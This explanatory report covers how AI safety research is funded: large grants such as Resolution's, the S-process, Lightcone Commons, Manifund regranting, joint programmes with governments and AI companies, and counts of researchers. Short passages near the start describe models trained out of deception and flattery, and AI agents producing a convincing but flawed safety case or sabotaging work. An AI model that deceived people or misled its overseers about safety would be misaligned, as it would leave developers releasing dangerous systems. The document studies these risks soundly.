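Research organisations used to buy computing power mainly to run experiments. Resolution also wants to buy a great deal of reasoning from AI models, which developers sell by the token, a small unit of text. Its researchers have used AI agents to translate the proof of a major theorem in geometry into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, a researcher and several agents wrote a 112-page plan, then one agent directed others as they worked out the mathematics, wrote the code and checked that the project was on track.

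The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens. A year at that rate would cost about $7 million, as much as employing 20 junior engineers at $350,000 each, which is what Kidd thinks leading AI companies pay. Formal proof is especially well suited to automation because the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow.

Other safety research may also suit automation if the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI agents proposed methods and data for training models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not trained for, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times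 larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same tests. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

The comparison is weaker evidence against human researchers than it seems, because they had only eight hours and had to produce "one-shot" methods, presumably with no chance to revise after seeing results. More importantly, someone had already worked out how to measure each of the ten failures. A donor can reasonably conclude that some tuning and testing will soon be cheap to automate, but not that agents can decide which dangers need a test.

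Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that important parts of alignment research lack such clear measures, call for judgement and are hard to supervise. AI agents could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with a systematic error that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. The developer would then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the work.

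Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time. It plans to have experienced people choose the questions, and to test results against both theory and experiment so that one check can catch errors the other misses. Money for computing therefore makes senior researchers more valuable. It may make beginners less valuable, because their work is often easier to specify and hand to an agent.

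Automated research could also use far more money than salaries do. If its early work succeeds, Resolution wants to be ready to raise $1 billion or more, at least ten times its initial target. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about that much to AI safety in all of 2026. Much of the money Resolution raised would go to the AI companies that sell the tokens.

### Investing in companies

Some people build safety tools in a company rather than a nonprofit. Jake Mendel's grant helped start one such company, Theorem. A company can take grants and also sell shares to investors.

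A donor who gives $5 million expects research in return and never gets the money back. An investor who puts in the same sum might receive a fifth of the company. If the company issues no new shares and is later sold for $100 million, the investor receives $20 million, which a charitable investor can spend on other projects. If the company fails, the investor gets nothing back, like the donor.

Investment makes sense when customers will pay for the result, such as software that monitors AI agents. It is much less suitable for a research finding that everyone can use for free. A company may also have to drop useful work that doesn't sell, and its best customers may be the AI companies whose systems it ought to criticise. Coefficient Giving warns founders that higher revenue does not necessarily mean they are doing more good.

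Project Tailwind will consider grants for charitable work by public-benefit companies, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It doesn't expect to fund other companies, but it can refer the best ones to investors who care about safety if the founder agrees. The Foresight Institute also accepts companies but asks them to explain why they need a grant. Investment advisers are in short supply, as are grantmakers, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, although dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into grants and investments over several years.

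### The case for large, fast grants, and the risks

Coefficient Giving believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years, in which case a six-month investigation takes up a large part of the time available. Speed also matters for recruitment, since a well-known researcher considering leaving a job may accept another offer while a funder deliberates. And one $70 million grant takes far less staff time than 350 grants of $200,000, which matters to a funder short of grantmakers.

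Funders can most easily defend a fast decision when the founder already has a long public record. They could quickly establish that Tsimerman was a great mathematician, but his medal is much weaker evidence of whether he can run an institute, a question a slower investigation might explore. Irving has led research teams before, but Resolution's growth would be hard for any manager to handle. If each manager supervised eight people, a staff of 80 would need about ten managers. Resolution intends to let its research directors control hiring and set their teams' direction, which should prevent every decision from waiting for Irving. The organisation therefore depends on finding several good directors quickly.

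Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries so that they can compete for staff. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally do, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. Higher pay enlarges the supply of independent researchers if it draws people out of AI companies or keeps them from joining. But Resolution's first researchers came from a government institute and another safety nonprofit. When safety groups bid for the same people, donors pay more for roughly the same amount of research, and groups that cannot match the new salaries lose staff.

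Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It currently has no plans to hire people who need substantial mentoring, which it says could reduce their opportunities. It hopes other organisations will train them, but that may not be enough if Resolution has hired the people who would have mentored them.

An organisation that expands on one donor's money is also at greater risk when the grant ends. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Epoch has other donors and sells some research and consulting, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's general grant in October 2026 was $451,000, about 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave that month. No other donor on Epoch's list could replace that support without giving far more than it does now. A funder could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that, if it decided not to renew, it would make a final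 grant that tapered over a year or more.

The $160 million for Resolution could have paid for 80 pre-seed grants of $2 million each, but experienced people are so scarce that Coefficient Giving may not have had 80 good founders to choose from. For untested groups, the larger obstacle may be getting funders' attention. Tsimerman had an answer within 12 days, while an applicant without a reputation who asked the Foresight Institute for $50,000 could expect to wait about three months after the deadline.

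## Who should choose the grants?

At Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker who investigates a typical grant now needs only one colleague's approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of outsiders to value the applicants and uses a computer program to combine their answers. Manifund gives individuals their own budgets and lets them choose the grants.

Foundation staff can follow a grantee for years and see its private plans, which helps them decide whether to renew a large grant. But they share colleagues, advisers and a strategy, so if they misjudge a line of research, they may turn down everyone who works on it. A panel can avoid this if its members think differently from one another, though they usually have less time than staff do. An individual grantmaker can act on knowledge that nobody else has, but can also overrate a friend.

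| | Foundation staff | Panel | Individuals with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifund |
| Who answers for a grant | The investigator and the colleague who approved it | Recommenders for their own choices, and the donor for the weight each one got | The individual |
| Time to a decision | 12 days to six weeks for two large grants in 2026, though some grantees wait in a queue | Five months from the deadline | Sometimes days |
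| Likely error | Repeating one mistake across many grants | Misjudging applicants through haste | Favouring people they know |

### How the S-process works

The fund's panel uses the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons.

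Typically, six "recommenders" read the applications. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant they evaluate, showing how much good each additional dollar would do, rather than proposing a grant. The curve usually slopes down, because the first $100,000 might pay for a group's best researcher and the tenth $100,000 for a project it cares about less.

The program then cycles through the recommenders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each recommender's turn, it gives a small sum to the applicant for whom that recommender values additional funding most, given what the applicant has already received from everyone.

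The donor decides last, choosing how much money to put behind each recommender after reading their reasoning. While choosing, the donor can see how the grants would change. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka told Austin Chen of Manifund that this lets a donor see what another $1 million would pay for before committing it, and still withdraw if the recommendations look poor.

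Suppose a donor has $600,000 to divide in steps of $100,000. Two invented recommenders, Ana and Ben, have equal weight, so each directs $300,000. They value each successive $100,000 to three applicants as follows:

| | Aspen | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 8, 6, 2 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 7, 3, 1, 0 |

Ana loves Aspen, and Ben sees no value in it. Both of them like Birch. The program goes through six turns:

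| Turn | Recommender | Best use of the next $100,000 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Aspen (9) | Birch (6) |
| 2 | Ben | Cedar (7) | Birch (6) |
| 3 | Ana | Aspen (8) | Birch (6) |
| 4 | Ben | Birch (6) | Cedar (3) |
| 5 | Ana | Aspen (6) | Birch (5) |
| 6 | Ben | Birch (5) | Cedar (3) |

Aspen gets $300,000, Birch $200,000 and Cedar $100,000. If the program had averaged the two recommenders' values and funded the highest averages, Birch would have received $300,000 and Aspen $200,000. The S-process therefore favours applicants with one strong supporter, which is useful when good research ideas look odd to most people.

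The donor can change this result. If the donor trusts Ben more and gives him $400,000 and Ana $200,000, Ana can afford only two steps for Aspen, and Ben spends his extra $100,000 on Birch. Birch then gets $300,000 and Aspen gets $200,000.

The program uses Ana's and Ben's numbers only to rank each person's own options, so neither can gain influence by writing larger numbers. But Ben's zero would have the same effect if he thought Aspen was harmful. To stop the grant, he would have to persuade Ana or the donor.

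Recommenders could also try to game the process. If Ben expected Ana to fund Birch, he might rate it low and save his money for Cedar. Habryka thinks donors should watch for this, which they can do because they decide last.

### What recommenders say about it

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach, one of the fund's 2026 recommenders, wrote that he found the required tasks took much longer than the 30 hours the fund had told recommenders to expect. With about 200 proposals, 30 hours would allow nine minutes for each. The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50. That would allow 36 minutes for each of the 50, not counting time for skimming and meetings.

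Zach thinks he read no application in full, and says recommenders often worked from AI summaries. Some also drew curves that did not match their views. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and this person changed some of them after Zach objected. (A commenter who may have been this recommender endorsed the critique but said the limit had made more sense in context.)

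Zach also thinks recommenders pay too little attention to what other donors will do. If Good Ventures intends to meet an organisation's whole budget, a grant from the fund mostly saves Good Ventures money. The fund's money would do more for a group that Good Ventures won't support. Full-time grantmakers are more likely to know which groups those are. They can also track an applicant from year to year, which nobody on a temporary panel is required to do.

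Zach still considers the fund clearly beneficial, and guesses that its grants achieve more than half of what a better process could with the same money. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Zach's specific criticisms but views the fund more positively overall. He has served as a recommender four times, sometimes spending several times the suggested 30 hours.

The fund reduces the five-month wait by letting selected individuals make quick "speculation grants". These individuals approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Applicants need one of these grants to be sure the panel will consider them, although a recommender can make an exception. According to the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had received one. In practice, most applicants have to persuade an individual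 before the panel considers them.

The people who run the process also have power over who gets money. Habryka told Chen that the fund had suddenly blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups, affecting about 25 organisations that had expected money. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. Habryka was planning a competing platform at the time, but Zach also complained about confusing new rules on advocacy.

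### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched that platform, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. Its application is shorter than the fund's, and its recommendations are planned for two months after each deadline. Evaluators don't have to look at every proposal, so an expert on interpretability can ignore applications about biology.

Lightcone Commons also changes how donors share a grant. According to its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose one donor has $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. The smaller donor pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger donor pays $75,000. The larger donor then pays the remaining $50,000.

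Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million, according to Lightcone Commons. Evaluators normally receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $5 million could earn $100,000. This payment could attract people who would not do the work unpaid, but it rewards them for persuading donors to give more, even when the next project is weak. Some evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, also work for groups that rely on donations, so donors need to watch for conflicts of interest.

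Donors on the platform can also give people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 the round awards to that project refills the person's budget. People who choose projects that others later value can keep making grants, while those who don't will run out of money unless a donor gives them more. The drawback is that people may start choosing whatever they expect the evaluators to like.

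### Regranting through Manifund

Manifund uses regranting, as the FTX Future Fund did. Its regrantors choose the projects, and Manifund handles the payment and legal work. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Most people know of one or two promising projects in their own specialty, while a professional who has already funded the obvious candidates has to search further.

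A foundation whose grants average over $1 million would have little reason to investigate a request for a few thousand dollars, but a regrantor can fund one. In 2023, Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had ideas for experiments that required little more than a desk and access to models, but he was unsure whether to ask for support. The regrantor Joel Becker gave him $7,200, enough for five weeks of research. A year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

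The speed of a grant can matter as much as its size. Manifund's regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000. A new group of Apollo's size would need about that much to pay its staff while it waited five months for an answer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's most impressive example is Timaeus, which studies how AI models learn. In August 2023, four regrantors (Evan Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd of MATS) together gave it the $143,000 it needed to get started. Timaeus grew and in 2026 became part of Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

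Manifund estimated the return as if the $143,000 had bought shares in Timaeus. It calculated that the shares would have grown 53-fold in value, to about $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total, so Manifund argues that this grant alone justified the whole programme.

If the $7.6 million figure is right, the programme would have more than paid for itself even if every other grant had achieved nothing, as long as none of the grants did serious harm. But the figure is based on what another donor chose to spend, and Resolution had been open for only about a month when Coefficient Giving committed the money. That grant is evidence that experienced grantmakers have high hopes for Resolution, but it doesn't measure what Timaeus discovered.

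The $160 million paid for Geoffrey Irving's team from the British AI Security Institute as well as Timaeus. Someone else might have funded Timaeus in 2023. Four regrantors backed it, which suggests that its founders already had a reputation. But money for AI safety was scarce after FTX collapsed, so a delay could have ended the project.

Selected successes like Timaeus don't show how well the average grant did. Manifund chose its best examples partly by asking an AI model to rank its past grants by outcome. The grants it featured total about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million. If 100 people each funded a project at random and five of the projects thrived, a list of only those five would make it seem that the funders had chosen well.

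A full list of grants would show how much money went to projects that failed or produced little. It would also show whether regrantors who chose well once did so again, which is better evidence of judgement than a single success. It would help distinguish grants that launched a project from those that added to other donors' funding. Apollo, for example, had already received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before Manifund's regrantors supported it.

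Manifund publishes a list of all its regrants, so an outsider could compare their results with those of another funder's grants. The fairest method would be to take every regrant from 2023 and every small grant the other funder made that year, and decide what counts as success before looking at the results.

### Are grantmakers the scarcest resource?

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grantmakers in 2025, who gave about $50 million each. Grants on Coefficient Giving's public list averaged about $1.8 million that year. If the team's grants averaged the same, each grantmaker made about 28, or one every 13 days.

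The number of grants is a better measure of grantmakers' workload than the dollars they give out. Coefficient Giving thinks a new grantmaker could plausibly direct more than $100 million in the first year, but the Resolution grant alone was $160 million. A funder can raise its dollars per employee by making bigger grants, but that doesn't help small applicants who are waiting for someone to read their proposals.

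Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff, and its closing of a call for proposals supports this. A funder with plenty of money would have little reason to turn applicants away if it had enough people to assess them.

The reader who objected to Coefficient Giving's recruitment post also compared it with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two, some with limited experience in AI safety, to direct millions of dollars. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if these people do the job well, and that the fund should stop if they do it badly. Coefficient Giving replied that, as far as it knew, nearly all of the fund's grants go to people who apply. It said its own new staff would probably spend most of their time deciding what the field lacks and finding founders, which requires much more knowledge.

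If so, the main shortage is of people who can do active grantmaking and managers who can train them. Coefficient Giving said that graduates had done well as general grantmakers and named four. Another reader replied that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, which may discourage other applicants. Part-time panels and regrantors could take over more of the ordinary applications, leaving full-time staff to look for founders.

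Regranting would have to grow enormously to replace foundation staff. Giving away $1 billion would take about 6,500 regrantors with $154,000 each. Manifund hopes to have about 35 in 2026, with a total budget of $5 million.

Other funders are short of different things. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in his first round as a recommender in 2021, but that there were plenty in 2024 and more in 2025. By 2026 his panel was short of money as well as time, and he would have been happy to give his choices far more than the fund had.

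### Speed and scrutiny

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and reduced the number of approvals. Its earlier practice helps explain why. In 2016, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research before a $500,000 grant. At that rate, $1 billion in grants would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people.

Fewer approvals mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. If each person independently noticed half of all bad proposals, an investigator and one colleague would catch 75% of them, and a third person would raise this to 87.5%. The third person would probably add less than that, because all three would rely on the same investigation. Someone who calls the applicant's former employer or reads the research separately is more useful than someone who only approves the grant.

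For example, when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, two of its technical advisers worked there. More approvals from people who trusted those advisers might not have changed the decision.

Quick approval makes the most sense for small grants that a funder can decline to renew. If a $50,000 project fails, the donor has lost little and may have learned something. A $100 million grant can draw senior researchers away from other groups and is hard to undo, so it deserves a separate investigation even if that takes another month. Coefficient Giving applies its one-colleague rule to a "typical" grant, but did not say in its announcement whether the largest grants need further review.

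### What applicants can find out

Rejected applicants often cannot tell whether a funder disliked their idea, doubted their ability or never had time to read their application. Those with no contacts at the funder are least likely to find out, so they may give up on a good project or keep submitting a bad one. Even well-connected people can be mistaken about a funder's reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he was seeing more and more misconceptions about what his team funded and why.

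Funders have explained more in the past. The Long Term Future Fund (2019) published some of its reasoning along with its list of grants. Habryka says GiveWell won donors' trust by letting them follow its reasoning, and complains that staff at Coefficient Giving have stopped publishing their ideas. On Lightcone Commons, donors can read most evaluations before they commit money, but the platform does not promise to show applicants the evaluations.

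Some secrecy is reasonable, because grantmakers need to write frankly about whether a founder can manage people, and publishing such a judgement could damage someone's career. But a funder can explain a decision without publishing everything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, asks its recommenders to give some feedback to the organisations they evaluate.

Funders could also share more information with each other. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why some organisations still had funding gaps. The fund's recommenders could then see whether Coefficient Giving had judged a group not worth more money or still had it in its queue.

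## Why fund jointly with governments, universities and AI companies?

Besides sharing information, funders can pay for research together. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up the Alignment Project with money and computing from governments, foundations, investors and AI companies. Its first round awarded over £27 million, or about $36 million, to some 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, is not a listed partner, so researchers could apply for up to £1 million from another source.

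### What each partner brings and asks for

Government agencies have credibility with academics, who are used to applying to them for funding and having outside experts judge their work. The National Science Foundation (NSF) usually has three to ten outside experts review each proposal, according to *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals it issued with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

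Government funding also comes with paperwork. UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a standard government contract that recipients can't negotiate. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. A nonprofit that won £450,000 for two years of work would have to spend nearly £19,000 of its own money before the first payment arrived. A university can easily cover that, but a new group might struggle. In exceptional cases, UK AISI may make one payment in advance.

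Universities can employ a professor long after a two-year grant ends, and their students can become researchers. But universities usually want to own what their staff invent and to recover the cost of buildings and administration.

AI companies can supply computing power and access to their models. Amazon Web Services provides computing power to the Alignment Project's grantees, and OpenAI has given Schmidt Sciences grantees access to its models. In return, the companies get good publicity and perhaps findings they can use. They may also want to limit what researchers examine. The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies set up with several philanthropists in 2023, said it would pay only for research on models already in use.

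A foundation can decide quickly and back an idea that most reviewers would reject. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to decide on its grant to Resolution, while NSF tries to answer applicants within six months. A foundation most often wants a say in which subjects a joint program funds. NSF's joint call covered ways to reverse-engineer what a model has learned and systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. Both topics had long interested Open Philanthropy, though NSF may have wanted to include them anyway.

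### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight the year before. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. The $12 million covers a narrower category than the $40 million that Open Philanthropy's technical safety team granted in 2024, but the new fund was still half as large as that broader total.

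The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants first submitted a problem statement of up to 500 words, a timeline and a rough budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* encouraged people who had never considered AI alignment to apply. However, every application had to come from a registered organisation, so a researcher working alone would have needed a host.

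UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and assigned each one a "research sponsor", an expert who was to spend four weeks helping the applicants improve it. A panel that excluded the sponsors then judged the full proposals, which was sensible because sponsors would probably favour the proposals they had worked on. UK AISI funded 60 projects, at most 7.5% of the original applications and about 59% of the shortlist.

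It had planned to answer applicants by 19 November, ten weeks after the deadline. The public announcement came in February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, though some applicants may have heard earlier.

Several of the winners are well-known academics from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information change people's behaviour. They want to apply this work to AI systems, which differ from people in that a developer can make them forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions this procedure will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague have designed a procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether it helps steer training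 towards safer models.

Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

### OpenAI's contribution

The February announcement added £12 million and six partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund and enough for 12 projects at the average award of £450,000. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant.

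OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why a company would pay for research it doesn't control. OpenAI thinks its staff are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in much theoretical work. Outsiders can also explore ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working.

OpenAI says that its money does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already been vetted. The timing supports this, since UK AISI had published its research priorities and criteria more than six months before it announced OpenAI as a partner. But UK AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI's statement applies only to OpenAI and not to the other partners.

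The advisory board is another possible route for influence. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government press release, lists seven members. They include Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The other three are academics: Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar. Expert advisers with no such ties would be hard to find in a field this small. UK AISI could solve most of the problem by publishing which decisions the board takes part in and when members must leave the room.

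### After the first round

In February, UK AISI promised a second round for summer 2026. By August it had closed applications and thought it probably wouldn't run a similar programme that year, but it expected to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI gave no reason. One possible cause is that Geoffrey Irving and members of its alignment team had left to start Resolution in June. UK AISI had offered grantees that team's advice throughout their projects. If the departures contributed, the launch of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving supported with its largest technical safety grant, weakened a public programme with similar aims.

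UK AISI does not appear to have published any results from the 60 projects. The awards are months old, and recipients must submit a final report when they finish.

### Three programmes from 2023

NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures planned to spend $20 million over two years on research into the safety of systems that contain machine learning. Small projects could receive up to $800,000, and larger ones up to $1.5 million if they tested their ideas on an actual system. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, so a donor's money supported a much larger public effort, though NSF might have spent some of its share on similar research anyway.

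NSF put $10.9 million into the first awards, for 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov. The winners included Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, from a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). NSF excluded research on protecting systems from attackers, but Open Philanthropy later devoted a whole group of topics to it in its own call. NSF has since archived the programme, but one of the partnership's awards runs until July 2027, according to the grant directory GrantEngine.

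In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI that is more capable than people. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, although OpenAI ran and publicised the programme.

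OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The people who had designed the grants could then no longer follow the research or plan another round together. OpenAI does not appear to have published an evaluation of what the grants achieved.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations, which together with the companies contributed over $10 million. Because the companies were paying for tests of their own models, they had an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administer the fund. Meridian invited selected researchers to the first round, which funded new ways to evaluate models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

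The second round was open to applicants and drew over 100 proposals. Eleven recipients, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the University of Toronto, shared more than $5 million. Meridian had announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over the fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

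| Programme | Size | Who ran it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | NSF | Archived, with at least one project listed as running into 2027 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | OpenAI | OpenAI dissolved the team behind it in May 2024 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | Two rounds, with the remainder going to narrow projects |
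| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | UK AISI | One round, with a similar one unlikely in 2026 |

Someone who entered the field through one of these programmes could not count on a second grant from it. When the money ran out, a professor would still have had a job, but a researcher at a new nonprofit would have needed another donor, very possibly Coefficient Giving.

### Contract terms that protect researchers

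NSF's joint programme had the clearest rule on selection. NSF managed the review and made every award decision. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review, read the proposals and see anonymised reviews, but had no vote. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The donors could therefore check that the review was serious, but could not favour a friend or block a critic. They also saw proposals that NSF rejected, which could have helped them find projects to fund on their own.

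The AI Safety Fund's experience shows that an independent administrator may close before the money runs out. The donors could have agreed at the start to replace the administrator only with another independent body.

Researchers also need a contract that lets them publish without a funder's approval. A company can fairly ask to see a paper early if the paper describes a security flaw, but the contract should set a deadline, such as 60 days, after which the researchers can publish regardless. The AI Safety Fund promised to make results public. NSF requires recipients to write a summary for the public and posts it exactly as they submit it. UK AISI asked applicants how they would share their findings, but a good answer on an application form gives researchers little protection if a result later embarrasses one of the partners.

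Ownership affects who benefits from the research. If a company owned a safety method it had helped fund, it could keep the method from rivals, and the public would lose much of the benefit that justified the charitable money. American universities can usually keep the rights to inventions they make with federal grants, while the government gets a free licence. A joint programme could go further and require recipients to let everyone use safety methods on the same terms. Start-ups in the Alignment Project must accept extra terms from the partners, and some of the private funders may invest in these start-ups. Those funders would then have a financial interest in whether a start-up publishes a discovery or sells it.

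Joint programmes also differ in whether a partner can withdraw. In NSF's programme, Open Philanthropy gave its money to NSF, which made the grants, so researchers had contracts only with NSF. Open Philanthropy could not have cancelled a project whose results it disliked, although the awards depended on NSF's own budget. In the Alignment Project, contracts can vary by funder. DSIT, the British science ministry that includes UK AISI, has a standard contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*, but it covers only the projects DSIT pays for. Other partners can use their own contracts, so two researchers chosen in the same round may have different rights if a funder withdraws. The partners could avoid this by paying their full contributions to one administrator before anyone receives an award.

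Joint programmes also need a rule for partners who join late. Applications to the Alignment Project closed in September 2025, five months before UK AISI announced OpenAI's contribution. A researcher who studies faults in OpenAI's models might have applied without expecting the company to help pay for the work. A rule that let recipients decline one partner's money without losing their award would solve this, if another partner could cover the cost.

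### Did joint funding reach people who would have refused one foundation?

None of the four programmes has published evidence that joint funding attracted recipients who would have refused a single foundation's money. To show this, a funder would need to know which recipients had refused such money or would have done so.

The Alignment Project attracted economists and physicists from outside the usual AI safety groups. But they may have applied because the grants were large or because UK AISI advertised them widely, rather than because the funding was joint. Schmidt Sciences' grants show that professors also take money from a single foundation when the terms suit them.

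NSF's programme is even weaker evidence, because it required recipients to acknowledge Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in their publications. Anyone determined to avoid a public connection with those donors would not have applied. The Pennsylvania roboticists evidently did not mind the requirement. They may never have considered applying to Open Philanthropy directly, which is different from refusing its money. At least two recipients in the AI Safety Fund's second round, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, had already taken grants from Open Philanthropy.

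Adding partners can also deter applicants. Someone who would accept government money might refuse a grant that came partly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and funders can't see how many people decide not to apply for this reason. UK AISI could test this before its next academic programme by emailing researchers who have never worked on safety, inviting a random half to apply to a government-only fund and the other half to a joint fund with grants of the same size. If the two groups applied at similar rates, the choice of partners would matter less for recruitment than for the money and computing they bring.

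## Has the money enlarged the field and improved its research?

The best available counts suggest that the number of people working on technical AI safety roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Philanthropic funding grew faster, but nobody has measured how many of the new researchers would have entered the field without it.

### How many researchers there are

Stephen McAleese produced both of the main counts of technical AI safety researchers by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each work on safety. The counts are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) found 277 researchers, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found 604. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) recounted the 2022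 data and gave an average of 267, but it does not independently confirm the earlier figure because it used the same list with minor changes.

| Date | Technical researchers | Who is in the figure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 277 | Staff of listed groups, plus about 80 others such as independent researchers and students | McAleese's range is 99 to 558 |
| January 2023 | 267 | A recount of the 2022 data | 90% range of 110 to 552 |
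| September 2025 | 604 | Staff of 67 active organisations | No range given, and probably too low |

McAleese fitted a curve to the 2025 data and got growth of 21% a year in people and 24% in organisations. The curve for people is unreliable because McAleese counted every organisation at its present headcount from the year it was founded. This puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow.

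Comparing the two totals directly gives growth of about 30% a year, but the 2025 list has no general category for people outside the listed groups. Excluding the 80 such people from the 2022 figure raises growth to about 45% a year. But McAleese missed some groups the first time, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching. For example, the Stanford Center for AI Safety was founded in 2018 but appears only in the 2025 list, with 20 people.

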